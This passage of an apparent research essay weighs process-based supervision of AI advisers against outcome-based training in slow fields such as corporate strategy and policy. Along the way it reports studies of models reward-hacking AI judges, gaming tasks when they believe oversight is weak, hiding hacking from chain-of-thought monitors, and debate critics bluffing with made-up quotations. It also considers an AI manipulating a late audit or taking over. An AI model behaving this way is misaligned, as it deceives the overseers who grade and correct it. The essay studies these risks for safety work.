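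Most of the wrong answers that Wang's judges accepted were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. An AI strategy adviser could similarly learn to write plans that read well but have one bad assumption in the middle, with nothing that looks like manipulation.

Both experiments used mathematics because checking against the correct answers exposes the hacking. For tasks without checkable answers, Wang summarises *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), by Yixin Liu and colleagues, which found that models easily exploited judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first. Models trained with judges that reasoned first also did well under a more trusted judge, but partly because they had learned to write outputs that exploit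 judges in general. This is worrying for slow fields, where a more trusted judge is the only check available.

Models may also behave differently depending on who they believe is grading them. *Why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight and about the grader's ability. Such a model could behave well when it believes an expert is grading it and game tasks at other times.

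### AI graders for research proposals

Human experts can't grade every proposal in a long training run, so an AI model would probably do most of the grading. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models can grade AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only labels in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which leaves 92 pairs of proposals. Human researchers agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

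Even that 60% might be mostly luck, because with 92 pairs the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The labels are also opinions, and nobody knows which proposal in each pair would have led to better research. A model with a perfect score would have learned what experts like, which may include ideas that disappoint when tried, as the AI-written ideas did in the study by Si and colleagues.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the human raters and the model. The commenter estimated that the raters spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while the model used little computation and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both scores. But no AI had been trained to write these proposals to satisfy this grader, and a grader with only 60% accuracy has little margin for the errors such training might cause.

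### Grading the proposal and grading the reasoning

Reading an AI's reasoning may help a grader catch a bad plan. Current models usually write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a model that is taking a shortcut often writes openly that it is doing so. But if this text affects the reward, training can teach the AI to write reasoning that looks good, regardless of what drives its choices.

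Google created this pressure by accident in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reproduces the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

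If the signs of hacking fairly measure how much took place, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, since 0.364 × 1.26 is about four times 0.112. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer affected the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention hacking less often. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

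*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's, and warns that later models could partly inherit the disguised reasoning if developers use it to start their training. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that rewarding clean-looking reasoning can help when the training pressure is light. The harm, like that of the trick in the table, seems to depend on how hard the AI searches.

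Process-based supervision, as Karnofsky and MONA describe it, doesn't require anyone to grade private reasoning. The reward can depend only on the proposed action and any explanation the AI submits with it. The AI can think first in an ungraded draft, which a separate monitor can read for signs of gaming. A developer who trained an AI strategist by grading every line of its reasoning, as some researchers do in mathematics, would be deliberately repeating Google's accident.

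Training still shapes an ungraded draft, because it reinforces whatever thinking led to an approved proposal, including thoughts about what the grader likes. But the AI gains nothing by leaving those thoughts out of the draft. If the monitor finds them, the developer can fix the weakness in the grader that the AI was planning to exploit. Lowering the mark because of what the draft contained would bring back the incentive to hide such thoughts.

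Drafts may become less informative as models improve. *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports that the model can do harder tasks than its predecessors without visible reasoning. In some tests, it and a sister model were more likely than earlier models to evade monitors that read only their reasoning. They rarely evaded monitors that saw everything they did. OpenAI has also observed models reasoning more about how they are being evaluated, and warns that such reasoning may not stay readable throughout training.

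### Debate and critique

Debate uses the AI's own abilities to help a weaker grader. Kenton and colleagues trained their model to also act as a critic that argues a solution is wrong and is rewarded more the less the judge believes the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, which closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. Reaching the peak took more training steps, partly because only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems.

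The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the critic often bluffed and made up quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver answer the critic offset much of this weakness.

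A developer can't just add an existing critique model, because critics that didn't learn alongside the solver did no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. Two simpler ideas also failed. Hacking began sooner when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, and accuracy peaked lower and then dropped quickly when the model had to set out its solution in numbered steps. Debate itself had a less encouraging result in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss. Accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

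It's unclear how much debate would help with strategy or policy. If the critic claims customers won't want a product, the judge has no quick way to check. Kenton and colleagues warn that in such fields a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

### Longer audits and rotating graders

Longer audits help if they bring in new information. In the simple model without tricks, raising r from 0.3 to 0.5 improves the expected quality of the winning plan by two-thirds, however many plans the AI drafts. Audits can also show when quick marks have stopped tracking quality. A developer could train on quick marks from an AI grader and, every month, have experts spend a day on each of 50 randomly chosen proposals. If the quick marks keep rising while the experts' marks don't, it's time to stop training or repair the grader. This won't catch a mistake that the experts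 share with the AI grader. If both overestimate how much customers care about price, both sets of marks will rise as the AI learns to propose discounts.

Rotating graders runs into the same difficulty. Haosen Wang used a Llama judge to score wrong answers that had fooled one of three Qwen judges. Answers that exploited the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge. Those that exploited the two larger ones partly fooled it, by 7% to 36% on a scale where 100% would mean that it accepted every wrong answer. The mistakes that remain in a strong grader may therefore be the ones other graders are most likely to share. Some graders should probably be kept out of training and used only as a check, since an AI can learn to exploit any grader that supplies its rewards.

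## Does the cost of ignoring outcomes shrink when outcomes are slow?

Weak graders put a developer at a disadvantage only if a competitor can do better by training on outcomes. In a slow field, the competitor may have hardly any outcomes to train on. The argument that process-based supervision can therefore stay competitive has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Outcome-based training gets its advantage from many informative outcomes.
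2. Slow fields supply few informative outcomes.
3. So a developer in a slow field loses little by ignoring outcomes.

The first premise has good support. DeepSeek's model improved so much at mathematics because simple rules could check an enormous number of answers. People also benefit from frequent results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues) found that accountability for outcomes improved accuracy in the ten-month forecasting tournament.

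The second premise is weaker because slow outcomes aren't always scarce, as the example of a bank's five-year loans shows. Ought may still be right that outcome data for forecasting, policy and institutional planning is expensive or impossible to gather.

### What a delay costs in a stable world

Christiano's formula and the later √(kT) bound make delay look very harmful because they allow for the worst possible sequence of events. Delay does much less harm if the world is stable, so that each option's results keep following the same probabilities. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that delay multiplies regret in the worst case but only adds to it in a stable world. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the added regret depends on how many results are still missing and doesn't grow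 as the learner keeps working.

An adviser that makes one decision a day and waits five years for each result is always missing about 1,825 results. Ignoring constant factors, the delay adds 1,825ρ to its total loss, where ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision. That figure is the same after a hundred years as after ten, while the worst-case bound rises from about 2,600ρ at ten years to about 8,200ρ at a hundred.

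In a stable world, a five-year delay in outcomes means that an AI trained on outcomes starts learning five years late. An AI trained on graders' judgments has no such competitor during those years. How long it stays ahead afterwards depends on how quickly outcomes accumulate.

### How many outcomes does it take to match a grader?

A simple model made for this comparison gives a rough sense of the numbers. It is not a published result, and its inputs are guesses.

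Suppose an AI drafts n plans, and the developer picks the one scored highest by either a grader or a predictor trained on past outcomes. If the scores correlate with the plans' true quality at r, the chosen plan is on average r·m_n standard deviations better than a typical one, where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For ten plans, m_n is 1.54, so with a grader at r = 0.2, the chosen plan is on average about 0.31 standard deviations better.

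The predictor's validity depends on how much it has to learn. Geneticists face a similar problem when they predict a person's risk of disease from thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Daetwyler, Villanueva and Woolliams (2008), in *Accuracy of Predicting the Genetic Risk of Disease Using a Genome-Wide Approach*, derived a formula for the correlation between predicted and true genetic values. Applied to plans, it is

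r = √(N·h² / (N·h² + M)).

N is the number of past outcomes, and M is the number of independent features that might affect a plan's quality. h² is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from the quality of the plans rather than from luck or circumstances. The lower h² is, the more misleading it is to judge a plan by its result. Poker players call this habit "resulting", according to the statisticians' magazine Amstat News (2026).

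The formula compares each feature's real effect with the error in estimating it. On average, each feature accounts for h²/M of the variation in outcomes, and estimating its effect from N cases adds an error of about 1/N on the same scale. The real effect's share of the estimate is therefore (h²/M) / (h²/M + 1/N), which simplifies to the expression under the square root. For traits measured on a continuous scale, the formula's predictions were usually within about 4% of the results of Daetwyler and colleagues' simulations.

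Let h² be 0.1 and M be 1,000. Rearranging the formula gives the number of outcomes the predictor needs to match a grader: N = (M/h²)·r²/(1 − r²). The table also shows how long a competitor would take to collect them, including the initial five-year wait.

| Grader's r | Outcomes needed | At 5 a year | At 50 a year | At 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 | 25 years | 7 years | 5 years and 4 days |
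| 0.2 | 417 | 88 years | 13 years | 5 years and 2 weeks |
| 0.3 | 989 | 203 years | 25 years | 5 years and 5 weeks |

Process-based supervision keeps its advantage much longer when outcomes are scarce than when they are merely slow. With five outcomes a year, the competitor would need 83 years to match a grader with r = 0.2, even if every result arrived instantly. With 10,000 a year, nearly all of the wait comes from the delay, and the competitor catches up within weeks of the first results.

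### A competitor can use both

Matching the grader is a misleading milestone, because a competitor can train on graders' judgments from the first day and add outcomes as they arrive. If the errors in the two signals are independent, their values of r²/(1 − r²) add together. The table shows the effect when the grader's r is 0.2.

| Outcomes so far | r from outcomes alone | r from both | Gain lost by using only the grader |
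|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 10% |
| 417 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 72% |

A developer who ignores outcomes thus starts to fall behind when the first ones arrive, and is losing more than a quarter of the possible gain by the time outcomes alone match the grader. With 50 outcomes a year and a five-year delay, the loss is zero for the first five years and reaches 20% after ten. It keeps growing because outcomes accumulate, while a grader who learns nothing new stays at 0.2.

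### Good graders can look bad

The r in this model is a correlation with quality, but studies of grant reviewers and business-plan judges measure correlations with outcomes, which include luck. The measured correlations therefore understate how well these graders judge quality. If luck is unrelated to the graders' judgments, dividing the measured correlation by h, the square root of h², gives the correlation with quality.

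The correction can be large. When h² is 0.1, h is about 0.32, so if a grader's marks correlate at only 0.1 with outcomes, they correlate at 0.32 with quality. A competitor then needs about 1,100 outcomes, instead of 101, to match her. If her marks correlate at 0.2 with outcomes, the number rises from 417 to about 6,700. Collecting that many would take 133 years at 50 outcomes a year, but only eight months after the initial delay at 10,000 a year.

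The same measured correlation of 0.2 would imply a worse grader where luck matters less. If h² were 0.5, the grader would be poor, and a competitor could match it with about 170 outcomes. To judge how competitive graders are, a developer therefore needs to know both how well they predict outcomes and how predictable those outcomes are. Predictability is hard to estimate in a field with few outcomes.

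### Are the inputs realistic?

The assumed values of h² and M may be far off for any particular field. McKenzie and Sansone's study of the Nigerian competition provides a rough check. They trained models on about a thousand firms, and the predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 with profits. With h² = 0.1 and M = 1,000, the formula gives a correlation of only about 0.1. The models probably did better because a few facts about the owners, such as age and test scores, accounted for much of the models' predictive power. Learning which strategies work may involve many more features, each with a smaller effect.

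A language model that has read thousands of company histories also has less left to learn. If only 50 features remained to be learned from new outcomes, the model would need 21 outcomes to match a grader with r = 0.2. Even at five outcomes a year, that would take about nine years including the delay, compared with 88 years for 1,000 features (M = 1,000). Records of past decisions could shorten the wait further by supplying some outcomes at the start.

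The competitor would also be slowed down because often the only record is whether a plan succeeded, so a narrow failure counts the same as a disaster. Daetwyler and colleagues extended their formula to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone has a disease. By that formula, if one plan in ten succeeds, the competitor needs about 1,200 outcomes instead of 417 to match r = 0.2.

They describe their formula as an upper bound for new cases from the same population. It assumes that the effects of different features are additive. But a low price might help a firm with cheap factories and ruin one without them. The competitor would then have to learn about combinations of features, which increases M.

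### When old outcomes go stale

The break-even times also assume that what worked five years ago still works. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, describe an extreme case in which the world changes abruptly about as often as results arrive. Every result is then obsolete by the time it arrives, so learning is impossible however long the learner waits.

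To add a milder version to the illustration, suppose an outcome loses half its value as evidence every five years, starting on the day of the decision. A competitor that gets 50 outcomes a year, each after a five-year delay, will never have evidence worth more than about 180 fresh outcomes. Its validity levels off at 0.13, so outcomes alone never match a grader with r = 0.2. If outcomes instead take ten years to lose half their value, the competitor catches up after about 29 years, compared with 13 in a stable world.

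Here the delay is a lasting disadvantage for the competitor, because each outcome has already lost half its value when it arrives, but plentiful data can still make up for this. With 10,000 outcomes a year and the faster rate of decay, the competitor's collection would be equivalent to about 36,000 fresh outcomes, and its validity would approach 0.88.

Graders' experience also becomes outdated. But a grader who hears that a new tariff starts next month can adjust her scoring today, while a competitor that trains on outcomes has to wait years for results from plans carried out under the tariff. How much this helps depends on how well she understands what the tariff will do.

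Early signals can help the competitor if their connection to the final outcome is stable. Vernade and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends books. Which books are popular may change every week, but the chance that someone who downloads a book goes on to read it may stay the same. The system can then use recent downloads to learn which books are popular, and older records to learn how often a download leads to reading.

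Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out when such signals reduce the worst-case regret. They help whenever the connection between signal and outcome stays stable and the number of possible signals is smaller than the delay, counted in decisions, but they don't help if that connection can change arbitrarily. For an adviser that chooses among ten options every day and waits five years for results, a signal with 20 possible values would reduce the bound on regret from about √(1,835·T) to √(30·T) over T decisions, nearly an eightfold improvement. A company that wants to use early sales this way would depend on their connection to long-run profit staying stable as the market changes.

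### Misleading and missing outcomes

Confounding, in which something other than the plan affects both which plan a firm chooses and how the plan turns out, also makes outcomes less useful. If confounding only adds noise, it lowers h². Lowering h² from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the number of outcomes needed to match r = 0.2, to about 830.

But some confounding doesn't average out with more data of the same kind. If company boards give their favourite plans more money and better managers, an AI trained on the results will learn to write plans that boards like. It will have learned from the boards' approval, five years later than an AI trained directly on their opinions. To avoid this, the competitor would need experiments, or some other way to separate the effect of a plan from the effect of the support it received.

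The AI's own advice also affects which outcomes anyone sees. Firms carry out the plans it recommends and drop the others, so it keeps learning about the kinds of plan it already tends to recommend and learns little about the alternatives. It could recommend a few unpromising plans to find out whether they work. An online shop can easily run this kind of experiment by testing a new button on some of its visitors, but few companies would spend five years on a strategy they expect to fail so that a supplier's AI can learn from it.

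Recorded outcomes can improve without the plans getting better. An AI rewarded for reported profits might learn to recommend cutting maintenance, which raises profits until the machines break. Farquhar and colleagues expect that relying more on outcomes in training will generally raise the reward a developer observes and lower safety. Some of the competitor's apparent lead may therefore come from reward hacking, and its clients might not notice for years.

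### From research grants to national policy

Many kinds of research outcome arrive slowly but in large numbers. The NIH funded about 4,500 grants a year in the period that the large citation studies cover. In the illustration, a competitor receiving that many outcomes would match a grader with r = 0.2 about five weeks after the first results arrived. Delay therefore gives process-based supervision little lasting protection here. It gets more protection from the fact that citations are a weak measure of quality. MONA's creators think their method is most valuable when outcome measures are imperfect and developers can't trust themselves to judge the AI's steps along the way. In a young field with few agreed successes, there may be no outcome measure to train on.

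*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) describes drug development as a series of filters, from laboratory tests through animal studies to clinical trials. A laboratory can test huge numbers of molecules quickly, but regulators approve only dozens of new drugs a year, often more than a decade after the work began. Companies usually check each decision against results from the next stage, not against approval. A laboratory test that predicts animal results well can therefore look successful even if it doesn't help find drugs that work in people.

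This limits what a competitor gains from having so many early results. In Scannell and Bosley's model, raising the correlation between a test and results in patients by 0.1 can make up for testing ten or even a hundred times fewer candidates. In the model of an AI drafting plans, raising the grader's r from 0.2 to 0.3 likewise improves the best of ten plans as much as drafting about 60 plans instead of ten would.

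A single firm may make only one comparable strategic decision every few years, but an AI adviser could have thousands of corporate clients. If 1,000 of them made similar decisions each year and let the developer see the results, outcomes alone would match a grader with r = 0.2 in five years and five months. A recession would affect many clients at once, so their results wouldn't be fully independent, but the developer could compare clients in the same market.

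Pooling outcomes across companies is probably the most serious threat to the argument that outcomes are too scarce to matter in corporate strategy. The more companies use an AI adviser, the more outcomes its developer can collect. The developer may still have trouble getting them, because firms guard their results and often change a plan before it is complete. Outcomes of routine decisions, such as where to open a shop, are much easier to pool than those of mergers, which differ from each other in many ways.

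National policy has the fewest outcomes to learn from. There are only about 200 countries, and they seldom adopt comparable reforms under comparable conditions, so wider use of AI advisers wouldn't add much data. But a developer would give up a lot by ignoring the outcomes of small administrative choices. A tax office, for example, can test two versions of a letter on thousands of people and have an answer within weeks.

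Waiting doesn't always turn a long-range prediction into usable data either. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found many were too imprecise to score. An AI would have the same problem with a government's promise that a reform will "strengthen the economy", since nobody can say decades later whether the promise came true.

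When outcomes are scarce, a competitor can't learn much from them, but the scarcity doesn't make the graders in process-based supervision any better. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work even though nobody had launched one like it before, and Ought attributes their confidence to a well-understood plan and well-understood parts. An AI trained on the judgments of such engineers could be good at its work as well as competitive, whereas one trained on political experts' judgments of a pension reform might be competitive only because its rivals have nothing better to learn from.

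## Can outcome-based training reach slow domains by another route?

A competitor that can't wait five years for results could train on old decisions whose results are already known. It could also train on quick tasks and hope the skill carries over to slow ones, or give an AI a long project and reward it once, after a person has seen the result. If any of these works well, slow outcomes protect process-based supervision from competition much less than the break-even model implies.

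### Old research papers as training data

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tried the first approach on AI research in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of ideas that the same conference paper had compared, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Each pair had been compared on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on most of them. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to predict the winner using 6,000 older pairs, and gave it a tool that found and summarised relevant papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included at least one idea published after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's original training data ended.

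The trained system picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for the same model and tool without the training. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions, 77% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75, far higher than any figure from grant review. An answer counted as correct only if the system chose the same idea when the researchers swapped the order of the two.

The comparison with people was much smaller, with 25 experts and 45 of the harder pairs, all about language processing. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. The system scored 64.4%, or 29 pairs against the experts' 22. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the system's score runs from about 50% to 77%. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raises the experts' score to 60.0%, two pairs behind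 the system.

Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 comparisons from the then-unpublished projects that researchers had carried out for Si and colleagues. It scored 63.6%, with an interval of about 47% to 78%, so it may have done no better than chance. Each comparison was between a new idea and an established method, so if most new ideas fail, favouring the established method would also score well.

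Training worked only when the model learned from bare labels marking which idea had won. When the researchers trained it on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had led to the right answer, its accuracy was about 48%. They suspect that the reasoning was mostly unsound, because the untrained model could barely do the task. The successful version therefore predicts which idea will win without giving any reasoning that a person could check.

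The system might also rely on superficial clues. It still did well when the older idea was the winner, and when the researchers attached a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea. They then had a language model suggest other superficial clues, such as more advanced mathematics, and tested 289 of them. On average, accuracy was 81.3% where the clue pointed to the right answer and 68.5% where it didn't.

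Published papers are also a biased record. Researchers tend to publish comparisons in which their own idea does well, and ideas that failed early rarely appear. The outcomes were also quick, since a benchmark score is available as soon as somebody runs the experiment. Wen and colleagues therefore show that a model can learn to predict quick results from thousands of past ones, but not that it can predict which research will matter in ten years.

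### A smaller model and other fields

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public benchmark leaderboards. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough to run on one graphics card, and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5. As in the earlier study, a correct answer counted only if the model gave it in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

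| Model | Language-processing pairs | Test pairs from Wen and colleagues | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, reasoning first | 25% | 20% | 13% |
| Trained on labels only | 77% | 63% | 46% |
| Trained to reason, with coherent reasoning | 71% | 62% | 48% |
| Trained to reason, with hollow reasoning | 71% | 67% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 61% | not tested | 46% |

The first column doesn't measure foresight, because its test pairs came from the same years as the training pairs. In the last column, which covers fields such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the trained models did no better than GPT-5 or only slightly better, although GPT-5 had no special training for the task. A model trained on the records of retail chains might likewise have little or no advantage over a general model when a client asks about a merger.

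Unlike the earlier study, this one got a model to reason its way to good predictions, by rewarding reasoning that ended in the right answer. But the reasoning often deteriorated. One version stopped writing any, and when the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. The version with hollow reasoning would say that one idea was better because it was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. It scored at least as well as the version whose reasoning made sense, so rewarding correct predictions did not favour sound reasoning.

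### Models trained to forecast events

Prediction markets and forecasting sites are another large source of past outcomes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 computer-generated ones. The model received news headlines from before a certain date, gave a probability, and was rewarded based on what happened. Later studies used fewer questions. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained on 5,120 events from the news. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the model search the web itself during training.

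These studies use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Each row below uses different questions, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Before training | After training | Larger model | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.202 (OpenAI's o1) | 0.151 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) | not given |
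| Afifi and colleagues | not given | 0.254 | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.189 |

Outcome training clearly improved forecasts in the first two studies. The third reports that its model beat every leading model tested, but the model's score of 0.254 is slightly worse than it would have got by answering 50% every time. The questions were hard, since the researchers had removed those on which the market was nearly certain, and the models couldn't see the market price. But traders did much better on the same kind of question.

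Such forecasters could eventually be valuable for strategy. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* argues that a strongly superhuman forecaster would let organisations make superhuman decisions by forecasting their outcomes. But most forecasting questions, like Tetlock's, ask what will happen, not what difference a decision would make. The horizons are also short, ranging from days to several weeks in *Future-as-Label* and from 7 to 90 days in the study with web search. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes that one forecaster trained on tens of thousands of news-based questions hasn't been tested with real money or in expert tournaments.

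### The trouble with old answers

A competitor could try to avoid the delay by training a language model on past business and government decisions whose five-year outcomes are already known. But the text the model has already been trained on often describes how those decisions turned out, so it could earn its reward by recalling the outcomes.

Forecasting researchers keep a model from already knowing the answers by using only questions that arose after its training data ended. In December 2026, a model whose data ends in January 2026 has at most 11 months of such outcomes to learn from. A five-year strategy launched in 2021 has a result by now, but the model would have read about most of its progress. A model with much older data would avoid this problem but might predict less accurately. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, whose data ended in 2021, its accuracy rose only from 45.0%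 to 53.7%, though it was also less capable in general.

Obscure records are more promising. The 6,000 comparisons GPT-4.1 trained on predated its cutoff, so they could have been in its earlier training data, yet it learned something from them that worked on later papers. A competitor could look for similar records in business, such as the thousands of plans from the Nigerian competition, whose results few people have written about. Training on these records would remove the delay, but they could still be too few, out of date or distorted by the support that favoured plans received.

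### Predicting is safer than acting

A model that predicts past events has no incentive to tamper with them. Last year's election result stays the same whatever the model predicts, so a causal influence diagram has no arrow from the prediction to the outcome. Turtel and colleagues define suitable events partly by their independence from the model. A model trained to predict such events could learn a lot from their outcomes without acquiring the incentive that MONA removes.

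An agent trained on outcomes can still cheat in smaller ways. The agent that Afifi and colleagues trained could make up to ten moves before answering, and it would have gained by finding a page that revealed the result, so the researchers used three layers of filters to keep such pages out.

The separation also weakens when a model is trained on events that haven't happened yet, as in *FutureWorld* (2026), which uses a continuing stream of live questions. If nobody sees the forecasts, this is nearly as safe as using old events. But if a company acts on them, the forecasts can affect whether they come true. A model that forecasts a product's failure might earn its reward because the forecast led the company to cancel the advertising.

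A predictor also doesn't write plans. A competitor could use one to choose between drafts, or to grade another AI's work, which raises other problems. It could instead train an AI directly on past records to write the kinds of plan that succeeded. That AI wouldn't be rewarded for the consequences of its own actions, but it could still learn bad tactics from the records, such as misleading regulators, if firms that did so made more money.

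### Do skills from quick tasks carry over?

General-purpose models already forecast well with little training for it. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, written with the forecasting company Mantic, says the best tournament results had come from combining an off-the-shelf model with a system that gathers relevant information. To the writers' knowledge, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast.

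ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasts, compares them with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024. The institute acknowledged this weakness and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Some of the top AI entries also include specially trained models, so transfer from other tasks can't fully explain the AI results.

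Other studies found much less transfer. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models, including four versions of Claude, on 3,000 resolved questions. Newer and more expensive versions of Claude weren't significantly more accurate. But the models had to answer from the question alone, so the test would have missed any improvement in finding evidence. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. In the study by Wen and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason, was little or no better than GPT-4.1 at predicting which research idea would win.

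Transfer therefore seems to happen, but unevenly. Training on outcomes can also have wider benefits. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that training a small model on questions about past news made it less likely to invent facts. But nobody can yet know whether any of these gains extend to five-year strategies.

Even strong transfer wouldn't necessarily put process-based supervision at a disadvantage. A developer using MONA can start from the same general model as everyone else and still use correct answers to train it on mathematics or past events. The developer does give up outcome training on long tasks in which the AI takes many actions, such as running an online shop for a month. That training may be the most useful for strategy, but none of these studies measured how much it adds.

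It is also the experience most likely to teach bad habits. An AI that learned to deceive suppliers while running a shop might do the same in a slower business, where nobody would notice for years. Testing it on progressively harder tasks gives some warning. Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who later joined the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of training an AI on easy physics problems and testing it on moderately hard ones to estimate how it will do on problems too hard to check. A commenter on his essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, objected that the AI may have learned to produce answers that look good to people, which on the easier problems would usually also be the right answers.

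### A single reward at the end

Byrnes thinks a competitor may not need to train on many slow outcomes. Carlsmith wrote in an essay that training an AI on whether a business strategy eventually made money would take a long time and provide few data points. Byrnes replied in a comment that people went to the moon without training on moon missions.

Byrnes imagines giving an AI $100,000 and promising to press a reward button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. After withdrawing the money, he would wait another year while lawyers and accountants looked for lawbreaking or other tricks. He assumes that the AI cares only about the button and can't yet steal it or brainwash him. He wouldn't have to understand any of the AI's decisions. Byrnes thinks it is easy to train an AI to seek eventual human approval, and he expects that goal to be enough for science and enormous profits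 "right up until catastrophe".

In this scenario, the late reward gives the AI a motive but teaches it almost nothing about business. The AI must already know how to make money or work it out as it goes. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on skills carrying over from other tasks. It also depends on getting the AI to care about a distant reward, and he cites no experiment showing that this is easy. A developer could reward projects that last a day, then a week, then a month, but an AI trained this way might still not care about approval five years away. The moon landing is also a weak comparison, because the engineers tested rockets for years and learned from many failures.

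Carlsmith asked Byrnes whether he meant that people can evaluate almost everything by waiting for it to fail. Many of Byrnes's examples work this way. A company with a bad head of marketing eventually notices that it has no new customers, and people find out that reward-hacked code doesn't work. Waiting is a poor way to evaluate a bridge, because people may die when it fails, and a worse way to evaluate research on controlling advanced AI, because nobody can withhold a reward from an AI that has already taken over.

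In some fields, bad work never clearly fails. Carlsmith includes philosophy, futurism, some kinds of political debate and part of AI safety research, because people can evaluate such work only by thinking and arguing about it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that research in areas where human judgment is systematically flawed will contain undetected errors, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it. Approval of such work after five years isn't much more reliable than approval on the first day. A late reward is therefore better suited to corporate strategy, where profits are measurable, than to a pension reform whose effects people may dispute for decades.

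The late reward is the most dangerous of these approaches. It gives the AI a reason to control everything that affects the final decision, including the accountants' investigation, which the AI has years to prepare for. Suppose an honest strategy succeeds 10% of the time and a dishonest one 20%. The investigation then has to catch more than half of the dishonest successes for honesty to earn the reward more often.

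Carlsmith suggests that AI systems could instead contribute to a long project by doing limited tasks with short-term goals, and mentions process-based supervision and MONA as ways to train such systems. He points out that an AI can judge a long-term plan without wanting it to succeed. Byrnes doubts that an AI unable to pursue long-term goals could do top-level safety research. If the same is true of corporate strategy, process-based supervision could be uncompetitive there even when a rival has no slow outcomes to train on.

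## Can graders learn from outcomes while the AI does not?

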